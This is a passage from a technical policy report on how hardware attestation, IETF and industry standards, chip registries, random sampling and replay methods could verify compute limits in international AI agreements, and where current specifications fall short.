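The wording of the fields can cause trouble too. Nvidia's current list gives "success" and "fail" as the possible values of the measurement result, but the failing GPU in Intel's sample has "comparison-fail". A policy that rejects only "fail" would let that GPU through. Intel's examples avoid this problem by requiring "success". According to Nvidia's list, only Ampere and Hopper chips pass the check on the chip's generation, but the newer Blackwell GPUs in Intel's sample pass it too. An engineer can fix either discrepancy in minutes, but two governments that had written Nvidia's list into a treaty would have to agree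 on what it meant.

The parties to an agreement might not need to agree on every chip's evidence format. Birkholz and colleagues point out that evidence is often specific to one vendor's device, but a verifier can express its results in vendor-neutral terms. An agreement could define the result that counts as compliance and leave each verifier to handle evidence from the chips it supports.

The result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the "passport" model, the attester collects it from the verifier and presents it to whoever asks. In the "background-check" model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which sends it to the verifier and receives the result. The attester can reuse a passport result with several relying parties, so it needs an expiry date. Intel's sample result is valid for five minutes.

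If the result meets the company's policy, the company releases the decryption key and the virtual machine loads the model.

### What a valid result proves

The company now knows that genuine Nvidia GPUs with particular identifiers signed their reports after the verifier sent its nonce, and that their recorded firmware and driver measurements matched Nvidia's reference values. It also has the virtual machine's measurements, and if it knows what they should be, it can tell which software the machine started with.

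Attestation does not prove that a system is working as intended, though Nvidia advertises it as confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". A driver with an undiscovered flaw still matches its reference value, and an attacker who exploits the flaw after start-up may leave the start-up measurements unchanged.

The result also doesn't include a count of operations. A GPU that has been idle since it started and one that has trained a model at full speed for 90 days can return identical measurements. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms such as compute meters, and another four years to deploy them widely enough.

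An operator could run a program that logs the work and include that program in the measurements. Attestation would then show that the approved logging program had started. The log would cover only what the program could monitor, so it would miss a job on another machine.

Nor does a valid result reveal the purpose of the work or the existence of undeclared chips.

Even for the declared chips, an inspector would need a list of identifiers to compare the results with. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a business that uses attestation to control access to its network. It doesn't want to admit every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer, so it needs a list of the laptops it owns.

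### A hundred failures a day

Attesting one server is simple compared with attesting all of a frontier developer's chips. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of such a developer training on more than 100,000 H100s.

If 100,000 chips attested once a day and 0.1 per cent of them failed for innocent reasons, there would be 100 false alarms a day. If each took an hour to investigate, they would keep about a dozen inspectors busy every day, and a real violation would add only one more alarm to the 100 false ones.

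Grouping the chips can make this worse. With eight GPUs to a request, the developer sends 12,500 requests a day. If failures are independent, about 0.8 per cent of these requests, again about 100, contain at least one failing GPU and receive an overall verdict of "false". A rule that suspended every GPU in a failed request would remove nearly 800 from use each day, about 700 of which had passed.

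Some failures go away by themselves. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists, for example, requests that time out and reference files that the software could not fetch. If all 100 failures were of this kind and a retry had the same 0.1 per cent chance of failing, only one chip every ten days would fail twice.

Some attestation failures recur on every attempt. On some Hopper GPUs, Nvidia permanently disables faulty memory channels so that customers can keep using the chip. This repair changed the measurements, and older drivers did not recognise the change as legitimate. Genuine GPUs therefore failed attestation with mismatched-measurement errors, which a verifier would also expect to see after tampering. Nvidia corrected this in a later driver. It advised customers who had not yet upgraded to show their security teams its notice, to confirm that the repair, not a security breach,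 was the cause. An inspector from a rival state might want evidence beyond the manufacturer's notice.

So a protocol has to define the kinds of failure and the response to each. It might allow an hour to retry after a time-out and a week to update an old driver, but require an inspector to examine a chip whose measurements still did not match. It would also have to specify whether the chip could keep working in the meantime. Allowing this would give a cheat a week of computing for every false excuse, but forbidding it might let a faulty driver update halt a training run that complied with the agreement.

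The most awkward case is a chip that doesn't respond. If the protocol allows missed responses, an operator can hide a chip by disconnecting it from the network. If every missed response counts as a breach, a single NRAS outage could put all 100,000 chips in breach at once. The parties could allow missed responses only during confirmed outages, but they would then need a record of those outages from someone other than the operator.

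## What standards bodies have specified so far

Engineers have standardised the lower layers of attestation much more thoroughly than the upper ones. Published specifications cover how a chip builds its identity, how it answers a challenge over a cable and how it packages its evidence. The specifications for AI workloads are mostly drafts or first versions from 2026, and they cover running finished models more than training them.

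Almost all of this work is meant to protect customers who rent machines, usually from the cloud operator or an intruder. The customer chooses the software and wants the machine's measurements to match it. Under a cap on training, the developer also chooses the software, but the developer is the party being checked, and matching measurements don't show how long it trained a model.

The party under suspicion may also own the machines, and chipmakers don't typically design commercial security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) adds the case of a state that compels a cloud provider to install compromised software. The software's hash would then mean very little to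 a customer unless an auditor had reviewed the code or the provider had published the code.

### Identity and firmware inside the device

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip, has add-only registers like those in Intel's TDX. The TPM 2.0 specification defines the commands for adding a measurement to a register and for signing the registers' contents together with a nonce. The international version, ISO/IEC 11889, dates from 2015. The Trusted Computing Group has revised its own version since then, so an agreement would have to state which edition applies.

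Servers commonly have a TPM, but it measures only what the main processor runs at start-up. An accelerator runs its own firmware, so it needs its own root of trust. TPM 2.0 also does not specify which values the TPM's registers should contain.

The Trusted Computing Group's Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) suits components with no room for a separate security chip. Each device holds a secret that only its start-up hardware can read. The hardware combines this secret with the hash of the first program, hands the result to that program, and locks the original secret away until the next restart. Each stage then does the same for the stage after it:

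s_next = F(s_current, H(next program))

Here s is the secret at each stage, H is the hash function and F is a one-way function that produces a new secret. The device derives its signing keys from these secrets. If somebody alters the firmware, the device computes a different secret at that stage and cannot sign with the approved version's key.

In the basic scheme, a legitimate update to the first program also changes the device's identity, so somebody has to certify a new key, which is awkward for anyone keeping an inventory. The core hardware specification dates from 2018 and, like TPM 2.0, doesn't define which firmware a verifier should accept.

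Caliptra is a root of trust that chipmakers can build into their chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started it through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. The circuitry and the first code that runs on it are open source. Caliptra uses DICE but has one identity key that stays the same when the firmware changes. It measures the chip's other firmware and signs the results.

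The project released version 1.0 in 2024, and version 2 adds signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. The H100, which went on sale in 2022, will never have the project's circuitry because nobody can add circuitry to a finished chip. The founders support the project, but that doesn't establish which of their newer accelerators contain the circuitry, so an inspectorate would have to check each model.

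Caliptra's design is public, so an inspector from a rival state could read it. But reading it wouldn't show that the factory had built the same circuit, or that the chipmaker had connected it correctly to the rest of the chip.

Firmware needs its own review, and in 2023 the Open Compute Project launched a scheme for this called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). A vendor hires an approved security firm to examine its firmware code, and the firm signs a short report that includes the firmware's hash. A customer who finds the same hash in an attestation knows which review applies. The Trusted Computing Group favours shared audits of this kind because nobody can audit every piece of software, and all of a vendor's cloud customers can rely on the same audit.

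S.A.F.E. reviewers look for security flaws. They don't certify that a program counts operations correctly. A treaty would also need reviewers whom both sides accept.

NIST, the American standards agency, published *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Special Publication 800-193) in 2018. Manufacturers that follow the guidelines build machines that protect firmware against unauthorised changes, detect corruption and restore a good copy. These properties help an owner whose machine is under attack, but the guidelines do not define a message that an outsider could use to check for them.

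### Messages and encryption between devices

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) standardises the exchange between a device and whatever is checking it. DMTF, an industry body for computer-management standards, published version 1.0 in 2019 and version 1.4 in 2025. The checking side requests a list of the versions and algorithms the device supports, fetches its certificates, sends a nonce and receives signed measurements. The two sides can also establish keys for an encrypted session.

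Nvidia has used SPDM in its data-centre GPUs since Hopper. According to the Trusted Computing Group, SPDM support in new accelerators lets the encrypted connection end inside the confidential virtual machine. The customer then no longer has to trust the host's operating system with traffic between the processor and the accelerator.

SPDM specifies the format of a measurement but leaves most of its meaning to the vendor. Measurement number 5 could be the main firmware on one company's accelerator and a configuration setting on another's, and both products would comply. So a verifier needs each vendor's documentation and reference values.

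PCI-SIG, the industry group behind the PCI Express connection between processors and add-in cards, introduced a feature called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) in 2020. IDE encrypts the packets sent between a processor and a GPU, for example, so that someone who taps the connection can't read them, and it detects changes to the packets.

In 2022, PCI-SIG published the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), which governs how a confidential virtual machine takes control of a device. The host configures the device, which then locks the configuration. The virtual machine uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) to check the device's identity and measurements, checks the locked settings, and only then lets the device run and access the virtual machine's protected memory. If the host later changes a locked setting, the device goes into an error state.

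TDISP lets a GPU read protected memory directly, so the machine doesn't need the bounce buffer described earlier. Nvidia advertises this capability for Blackwell, but the CPU and the software between it and the GPU have to support it too.

IDE and TDISP apply to PCI Express. The accelerators in a training cluster exchange most of their results over other links, such as Nvidia's NVLink or the data centre's network. An inspector could therefore know that every GPU had a properly encrypted connection to its server and still not know how many GPUs had worked on the same model.

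### How the IETF packages evidence

*Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)*, the document list of an IETF working group, had 60 entries in late November 2026. Eight were RFCs, the IETF's published specifications. Seventeen were drafts that the working group had adopted, one of which had expired, and 35 were proposals from individuals. Anyone can submit a proposal, so its presence on the list does not indicate that the IETF agrees with it.

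| Specification | What it fixes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RATS Architecture (RFC 9334) | Names for the parties and their messages | Informational RFC, January 2023 |
| Entity Attestation Token (RFC 9711) | A signed container with common fields | Proposed Standard, April 2025 |
| Conceptual Message Wrapper (RFC 9999) | A common wrapper for different kinds of attestation message | Proposed Standard, July 2026 |
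| Endorsements | How manufacturers' statements enter the appraisal | Draft 13, 14 October 2026, awaiting publication |
| Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) | A format for reference values and endorsements | Draft 12, 1 November 2026, in the working group's last call |
| Reference Interaction Models | Ways of requesting and delivering evidence | Draft 20, 28 October 2026, in the working group's last call |
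| Concise Selector for Endorsements and Reference Values | How a verifier asks for the values it needs | Draft 08, 30 October 2026 |
| Attestation Results for Secure Interactions | A common vocabulary for verdicts | Draft 11, 30 October 2026 |
| EAT Attestation Results | A signed format for verdicts | Draft 06, 19 November 2026 |
| Epoch Markers | Broadcast numbers that show evidence is fresh | Draft 09, 16 November 2026 |
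| Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers | How several verifiers share a check | Draft 01, 30 October 2026 |
| Geographic Attestation Results | Verdicts about location | Draft 01, 16 November 2026 |

RFC 9334, which supplied the terms for the rented-server example, is only informational, and no product can pass or fail a test against it.

The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is closer to what Aarne meant by a precise standard. It defines several of the fields in the Intel and Nvidia results described earlier, including the device identifier, the hardware model and the debugging status. EAT defines "disabled", the debugging status in Intel's sample, to mean only that debugging is off at the moment, so somebody may have used it an hour ago. An inspector would want to know whether debugging has been off ever since the device started, and EAT has a separate value for that.

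Most EAT fields are optional, so two products can both issue valid tokens that share almost no fields. The parties to an agreement would therefore need a profile, a document that lists the fields required for a particular use. The working group has begun a profile for assigning devices to virtual machines, the step that TDISP protects. Version 00 appeared on 30 October 2026.

Two smaller specifications were close to completion in July 2026. The RFC Editor announced one, the Conceptual Message Wrapper, on 14 July in *RFC 9999 on Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW)* (2026). The other, a format for individual measurements, was in final review a few days earlier, according to the RFC Editor's *RFC-to-be 10013 (draft-ietf-rats-eat-measured-component)* (2026), and appears to have become an RFC the same month.

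#### Reference values and the software that uses them

The longest draft in the table, the 163-page *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), defines a common format for the values against which a verifier compares its evidence. A chipmaker, a firmware supplier and a server's owner can each use the format to describe the part they know best. The draft also sets out a four-phase process for combining these statements with the evidence the verifier receives.

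To rule out old drivers with known flaws, a manifest in this format can give a minimum security version number instead of an exact value. If the minimum is 7, firmware with number 9 passes and firmware with number 6 fails. A manifest can also describe states that a device should not be in. Somebody still has to choose the minimum, but the format lets them express it in a form that any compliant verifier can read.

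A manifest can have more than one signature, so two governments could require both the chipmaker and a joint inspectorate to sign before their verifiers accepted a new driver. The draft doesn't propose this, and the governments would have to decide what happens if the inspectorate refuses to sign.

CoRIM's five authors include engineers from Nvidia, Arm and Huawei, which shows that American and Chinese chip engineers can work on the same attestation format without waiting for their governments to agree on a treaty. Participants in the IETF speak for themselves, not their employers, so this work doesn't commit Nvidia or Huawei to anything.

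Like every IETF draft, CoRIM expires after six months unless renewed, and it includes a notice to cite it only as "work in progress". This makes it a poor choice to name in a treaty. Nearly four years after RFC 9334, CoRIM is still unfinished, but Nvidia already publishes CoRIM-based reference values for its BlueField-3 network processor.

Veraison, a project of the Confidential Computing Consortium, provides open-source components for building a verifier, and Birkholz and colleagues list it as an implementation of CoRIM. An inspectorate could use Veraison to run its own verifier instead of sending all its evidence to a chipmaker's service. The inspectorate would still need the chipmaker's certificates and reference values, and engineers to write support for each new device.

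#### Verdicts that other people can use

Several of the remaining drafts concern the verifier's output. Attestation Results for Secure Interactions sorts results into tiers such as "affirming", "warning" and "contraindicated", and EAT Attestation Results puts them in a signed token. They would give verifiers a common way to express the vendor-neutral results described earlier. Both were still working-group drafts in November, although the IETF had set milestones for them in the spring.

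An individual proposal, last revised in July 2026, applies this verdict format to an Intel confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU attached. The composite check in the rented-server example covers the same combination, but its result is currently in Intel's own format. The working group has not adopted the proposal.

A draft standard for Direct Anonymous Attestation reached last call in the working group but then expired. It would let a device prove that it is genuine without revealing which device it is, which would suit a cloud company that didn't want a verifier to track its hardware. But an inspector counting chips needs to recognise each one, so an agreement would have to settle how much anonymity to allow its members.

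### Attestation over an encrypted connection

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts most traffic on the web. When a browser connects to a bank, TLS lets it check that the server is entitled to use the bank's address. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026) points out that this check gives no assurance about the server's hardware or software.

A dishonest server could obtain a genuine attestation report from a compliant machine elsewhere and pass it off as its own. Engineers therefore want to bind the report to the connection it is sent over, so that a client can tell that the machine at the other end produced it.

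The IETF page *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* describes a separate working group's plans for a protocol for TLS 1.3 in which one or both sides attest, with fresh evidence for each connection. Researchers are to analyse the protocol's security formally while the group writes it. The charter forbids changes to TLS itself, including new messages and changes to how it derives keys.

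*Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026) offers one candidate, which permits any attestation technology and lets both sides use it. In *draft-fossati-seat-early-attestation and the charter*, a post to the group's mailing list, a participant objected that the draft "plainly violates" the charter because it adds a message and extends the key derivation, but took no position on whether the mechanism was secure. Such disputes are ordinary in standards work, but they give some idea of how far a working design can be from an agreed one. The group's document on use cases was still at version 00 in July 2026.

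Once finished, attested TLS would be useful to an inspectorate that collects reports from thousands of servers over the internet.

### TRACE and other records of AI workloads

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) comes closest among these specifications to a standard record of what an AI system did. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing for AI, introduced it in June 2026. It was aimed at AI agents, programs in which a model uses other software to carry out tasks. The developer preview on the Python Package Index, PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments. The record contains:

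- the model's provider, name and version, and a hash of its weights
- the type of trusted execution environment, with its measurement and a link to reference data
- a hash of the policy that applied to the agent, and whether the system was enforcing it
- the sensitivity of the data, here "confidential"
- a hash of the log of the agent's calls to other tools, and the number of calls, here three
- information about how somebody built the software
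- the verifier's identity and its verdict, here "affirming"
- a link to an entry in a public registry, and a public key

All of this goes into one Entity Attestation Token (EAT), which a recipient can check without contacting the issuer. The registry is append-only, so nobody can replace an old record without being noticed. Version 0.1 supports Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Nvidia's H100, and a generic option for other GPUs is planned for version 0.2.

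A hash of the tool log lets an auditor who later receives the full log confirm that nobody has altered it, but the hash alone doesn't show what the agent did. The policy hash works the same way, so the auditor needs the policy itself to learn what the agent was allowed to do.

The model's weights are harder to attest. The sample names a Claude model, whose weights Anthropic doesn't publish. If the agent runs in a customer's confidential virtual machine but sends its requests to a model on Anthropic's servers, the virtual machine has no weights to hash. It would have to copy a hash from Anthropic, and the attestation would show only that the agent's software had recorded the hash it received. With an open-weight model on the customer's own machine, measured software could calculate the hash directly.

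The sample has no nonce, so a recipient would have to judge its age from the timestamp and the registry entry. The timestamp, 1750676142 in Unix time, falls on 23 June 2025, but the registry link is dated 23 June 2026. This is presumably a mistake in the example, but a verifier that accepted the mismatch would accept a record a year out of date.

TRACE also depends on unfinished work. Its list of component standards includes the IETF's draft format for verdicts, but gives the file name of the separate draft that defines the vocabulary. Both drafts have changed since TRACE appeared.

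In August, OPAQUE gave TRACE to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The Linux Foundation (2026) named AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute as TRACE's other developers. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE said in the same announcement that the move meant "no single company gets to define what counts as proof". That is true of the record's format, but the measurements inside it still depend on keys that AMD, Intel or Nvidia controls, and Nvidia was not among the named developers.

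It is less clear who will do the technical work. OPAQUE (2026) announced that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, would host it. Infosecurity Magazine later corrected its article, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), after learning that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements.

The Linux Foundation reported nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE library in about ten weeks. Automated systems also download packages, often many times a day, so this figure doesn't measure how many organisations produce TRACE records or how many people check them.

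TRACE seems well suited to OPAQUE's goal of letting enterprises compare evidence from different clouds. However, its sample record counts only tool calls. It has no field for the number of accelerators, the operations performed or the length of a training run, which a commitment about compute might cover.

Individual proposals at the IETF also concentrate on running models. One, last revised in July 2026, defines an "attested inference receipt". Two more, from 25 and 26 November, cover attesting which model a system has loaded and tying an output to the run that produced it. Another covers signed records of electricity generation. Judging by their titles, none of the 60 documents on the IETF list is about counting training operations.

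### The formal standards bodies

In 2025, the ITU discussed hardware for enforcing AI agreements. According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, Atlas Computing presented Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), a research concept for security mechanisms added to data-centre accelerators. The mechanisms would apply rules that governments or companies had agreed on. The parties could update these rules through a shared, cryptographically protected channel without replacing the hardware.

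FlexHEG is meant to be flexible because nobody yet knows which rules will be appropriate. Its designers would put adaptable hardware in place and leave the rules for later, which bears directly on whether agreements must wait for standards. The parties would still have to standardise the update channel, in particular whose signatures could change a rule. The ITU report describes a presentation at an event and, unlike an ITU standard, doesn't set requirements that a chipmaker could build to.

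CNAS recommended in December 2024 that NIST work with industry, ISO and an IEEE committee on AI standards to strengthen the security of AI hardware, extending existing standards rather than writing new ones. As an incentive, it also proposed that the Commerce Department exempt chips with specified security and governance features from new export restrictions. The department would have to define those features precisely enough for exporters to know whether a chip had them.

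When Ruiloba Portilla reviewed the existing standards in 2025, minimum verifiability requirements were still missing.

The best-known formal standards for AI don't cover attestation or verification of infrastructure. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, specifies a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. An auditor can certify that a company has assigned responsibilities and assesses its risks, but the certificate doesn't establish how much compute the company used. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, are writing standards for the AI Act's requirements on high-risk systems, such as risk management and record-keeping. The 10^25 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models is in a different part of the Act.

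### Standards for each kind of commitment

The table lists the four kinds of commitment alongside the specifications that could support them. None of the specifications covers completeness for any of the four. A gap in the specifications doesn't necessarily rule out a commitment, because inspectors, company records or a court may be able to fill it.

| Commitment | Specifications that could help | What is still missing |
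|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | DICE, Caliptra and SPDM for the identity and firmware of each chip; CoRIM for approved software; EAT to carry the evidence | An agreed counting rule, a protected counter of operations, and a way to combine totals across chips, sites and dates |
| Limit on where chips are | DICE, SPDM and EAT to recognise a chip; the IETF's draft on geographic results | A finished format, location evidence that the owner can't fake, and a record of who uses the chip remotely |
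| Limit on what may run | TPM 2.0 and DICE for start-up software; TDISP for the link to the GPU; TRACE for the model and policy | Checks that continue throughout the work, reviewers whom both sides accept, and any test of the user's purpose |
| Duty to report | EAT for signed statements; attested TLS to deliver them; TRACE's registry to prevent later changes | A common definition of a reportable training run, a standard form for the report, and proof that the developer left nothing out |

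## From one attested chip to a verified data centre

A cap on training applies to thousands of chips over several months, so someone has to combine their separate attestation results into one statement about the cluster. Someone also has to show that this statement leaves nothing out, because the operator decides which chips to present.

Baker and colleagues split the search for omissions into two jobs. The operator of a data centre that inspectors know about has to account for everything its chips did. Inspectors also need some assurance that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large collection of chips scattered over many sites.

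### Two thousand results for one cluster

Intel's composite check would need 2,000 requests to cover a cluster of 16,000 accelerators once, with eight in each server. Checking eight GPUs in one request establishes only what each of them is. Protecting a job that they share also requires encrypting the links between them. Ansari reported in April 2026 that confidential computing did not yet support jobs running on several GPUs, but that statement is a poor guide to newer chips. It goes back to work on the H100 generation, which also mentioned Nvidia's suggestion that the next generation would add such support.

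Software can condense the 2,000 results into a single value with a Merkle tree. It hashes each result, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing until one hash is left, called the root. Changing or dropping any result changes the root. To confirm that a server's result is in the tree, an inspector needs that result and 11 hashes from the tree, because 2^11 is a little over 2,000. But the root would be just as valid if the operator owned another 500 servers and never put their results in the tree.

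The parties can't require every chip to pass either. At the 0.1 per cent rate of innocent failures in the earlier example, the chance that all 16,000 chips pass on a given day is about one in nine million. A limit of 32 failures, twice the expected number, would be more realistic.

The combined result still contains no count of operations. Ansari describes three ways to build a meter into a chip:

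- Thousands of tiny security blocks spread across the chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up at most 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks this budget looks tight once designers add protection against electrical attacks.
- A separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure, which monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. FlexHEG works this way. The published designs do not address how much it would slow the chip down.
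- The performance counters that H100s already have. This is the cheapest option and the easiest to cheat.

He suggests using the existing counters for domestic regulation, where operators mostly cooperate, and the guarantee processor for treaties. He found no working prototype of a meter built for this purpose.

### Looking for undeclared chips

A registry gives each advanced chip an identifier and follows it from the factory until its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium. Ansari considers registries feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories were making chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. The inspectors' basic calculation is a subtraction:

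missing chips = chips made − chips at declared sites − chips known to be destroyed

Suppose factories have made 1,000,000 H100s, inspectors can find 985,000, and owners can prove they destroyed 10,000. The missing 5,000 are only 0.5 per cent of the total, but at 40 per cent utilisation they could finish a run of 5 × 10^25 operations in under ten months. The registry would therefore have to be accurate to a fraction of a per cent, and somebody would have to track down the chips sold before the registry started.

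Physical inspection needs no new technology, and Ansari classes it as deployable now. Inspectors can compare the serial numbers in the racks with those in the registry. But visits are labour-intensive, and each one shows only what was there on that day.

Electricity data can help inspectors decide where to visit. At their rated 700 watts each, the 5,000 missing H100s would draw 3.5 megawatts, plus power for cooling. That load is hard to hide from the power company, and infrared images may show the heat. But it is also normal for a factory or an ordinary data centre, so the inspectors would have a list of buildings to rule out.

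Cloud companies' records are the easiest evidence to collect because the companies already log chip-hours, power and network use for billing. Ansari cites classifiers that used such data to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Even at that accuracy, most flagged jobs would be false alarms if training runs were rare. If 10 of 1,000 jobs were training runs and the classifier was wrong 5 per cent of the time in both directions, it would flag nine or ten of those runs along with about 50 other jobs. No one has systematically tested such classifiers on customers trying to evade detection.

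A customer can also split a training run into smaller ones. Ansari notes that a developer could in theory have disguised the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, as 58 separate runs of 10^22. The parts of a split run need to communicate less than they used to. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and the machines training one such model, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only every 38 minutes. An inspector looking for constant heavy traffic between sites would miss such a run. It is still unclear whether these methods can keep up with frontier training.

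### Recording the traffic

Inspectors can learn much more at a site they know about, because they can monitor its network links. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every link between a data centre and the outside world to copy and hash the traffic. The operator keeps the traffic, and the inspectors receive only the hashes, which do not reveal the prompts, the answers or the model. If the inspectors later ask about a hash, the operator has to produce data that matches it, so it cannot rewrite the record.

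The operator also declares which jobs produced the traffic, and the inspectors can check whether those jobs account for it. A covert job can still run inside the building, but the operator will struggle to get the results out, because outgoing data has to match something declared. This works only if data cannot leave by another route, so guards and sensors have to monitor the site. The device must also rewrite the details where the operator could hide a message, such as the exact timing of each packet and the spare fields in its header.

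Cankaya and colleagues expect that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their design is for data centres that serve finished models to customers, not for training, where most of the traffic flows between the accelerators and never reaches the outer links. The design also does not cover undeclared sites.

### What 300 random checks can establish

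Nobody could recheck all the work of a large data centre, but a random sample goes a long way. If a share f of the declared items is false, one random check misses with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss with probability (1 − f)^n. So the chance of finding at least one false item is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of the items are false, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If 0.1 per cent are false, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. The total number of items doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks work as well for ten billion requests as for 100,000.

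The formula holds only if the operator commits to its records before it learns which ones the inspectors will choose, and cannot predict the choice. Otherwise, it could make only those records honest.

The 95 per cent figure assumes that checking a false item always detects it. If checks detect only half of the false items they examine, 300 checks have a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one, and inspectors need about 600 checks to get back to 95 per cent.

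Checks must not flag honest work either. If each check has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, an honest operator has a 95 per cent chance of triggering at least one alarm in 300 checks. With perfect checks, an operator that falsifies 1 per cent of its records has the same chance of being caught in 300 checks.

Most importantly, the false items must be among those the inspectors can draw. A job on undeclared chips has no record, so inspectors have no chance of picking it, however large the sample is.

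### Replaying pieces of a training run

Ansari describes two proposals for checking training. In proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and records which data it used between snapshots. An inspector picks two consecutive snapshots, loads the first on a trusted cluster, repeats the training between them and checks whether the result matches the second. In Shavit's version, firmware on the chips would hash the snapshots during training, so that the developer could not make them up afterwards.

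Inspectors are more likely to find a false piece if each piece covers less training time. Suppose the 16,000-chip cluster trains for 90 days and saves a snapshot every hour. A trusted cluster with 160 of the same chips needs about 100 hours to replay one hour of this, so it can replay 21 pieces in 90 days. If 1 per cent of the pieces are false, it has a 19 per cent chance of finding one. With a snapshot every four minutes, it can replay 324 pieces in the same time, and its chance rises to 96 per cent. But the developer would then have to keep about 26 petabytes (26 million gigabytes) of weights for a model with 400 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each.

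Researchers have applied the same principle to smaller jobs. According to *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), the VeriML system checks sampled training steps so that customers pay for the computing they received, and AFTUNE audits fine-tuning by checking sampled blocks of work inside a trusted execution environment.

Ansari rates the method as still needing research for frontier training, and nobody has proved the existing schemes secure. One of the harder problems Baker and colleagues list is detecting code and data that a developer has designed to pass a partial replay.

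### Why the same program gives different numbers

Replay is difficult because a computer can give different answers to the same sum. Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the result can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it at 1.00. If you add the two small numbers first, you get 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

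A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel. How it groups them depends on its circuits, the software version and the batch size (the number of requests it processes together). Different chips also use slightly different approximations for functions such as exponentials.

The resulting differences are usually tiny. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured them in models that turn text into lists of numbers. Changing the batch size altered the output by about 10^-7 in 32-bit arithmetic and 10^-4 in 16-bit, but by up to 0.03 in one 8-bit format.

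A language model writes one token at a time, so if two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding error can decide between them, and the model then continues from a different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and gave 80 different answers.

### Accepting small differences

Karvonen and colleagues' own method tolerates rounding errors and measures whether the differences are larger than rounding can explain. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the server normally adds some random noise before it picks the highest. If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, they add the same noise. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model, finds the token that it would have picked at each position, and calculates:

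δ = (verifier's token: score + noise) − (provider's token: score + noise)

The verifier calculates δ from its own scores for both tokens. If the verifier and provider chose the same token, δ is zero. If they chose different tokens with nearly equal scores, δ is small, and rounding could explain the difference. If δ is large on average over many tokens, the provider probably used a different model or different settings.

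Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. They measured accuracy on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect), at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. When the provider secretly compressed the model's weights to 4 bits, the method scored above 0.999 within 300 tokens. A subtler change, compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

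The method worked less well when the pool of honest examples mixed different GPUs. For the largest model, it could not reliably detect a small increase in the randomness setting or a simulated bug that affected 1 per cent of tokens. Using the same hardware and software for both sides solved this, as did a statistic that gave more weight to rare large differences.

With the largest model, one of the honest set-ups, which used a different software library, produced differences about as large as those from the 8-bit compression. Karvonen and colleagues left this set-up out of their main results because including it would have made the compression look normal. An agreement's drafters would also have to decide whether to exclude such a library, and if they did, a firm that used it could fairly complain that it had done nothing wrong.

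A second version of DiFR compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal numbers and can detect 4-bit weights from only two tokens. However, it shows only that the right model processed the text, not that the model generated it, because the provider could have produced the text some other way and run it through the model afterwards.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) has the provider publish a hash of its model and log the scores used to choose each token. An auditor then asks for proof on a random sample of requests. The log takes about a kilobyte per token, and the provider can delete it after the audit period. At two trillion tokens a day, the log could grow by up to two petabytes a day, so a longer audit period would raise storage costs.

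### Reproducing every bit

*EigenAI* (2026) argues for allowing no difference between outputs. If honest reruns can disagree, two parties to a dispute can't settle it by checking whether their outputs are equal, and end up arguing about probabilities.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that exact replay is more practical than it sounds. With the same type of chip, software and settings, repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different physical cards. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added parallel results in whatever order they arrived. For everything else, the operator needs to record five things:

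- the type of chip
- the exact weights
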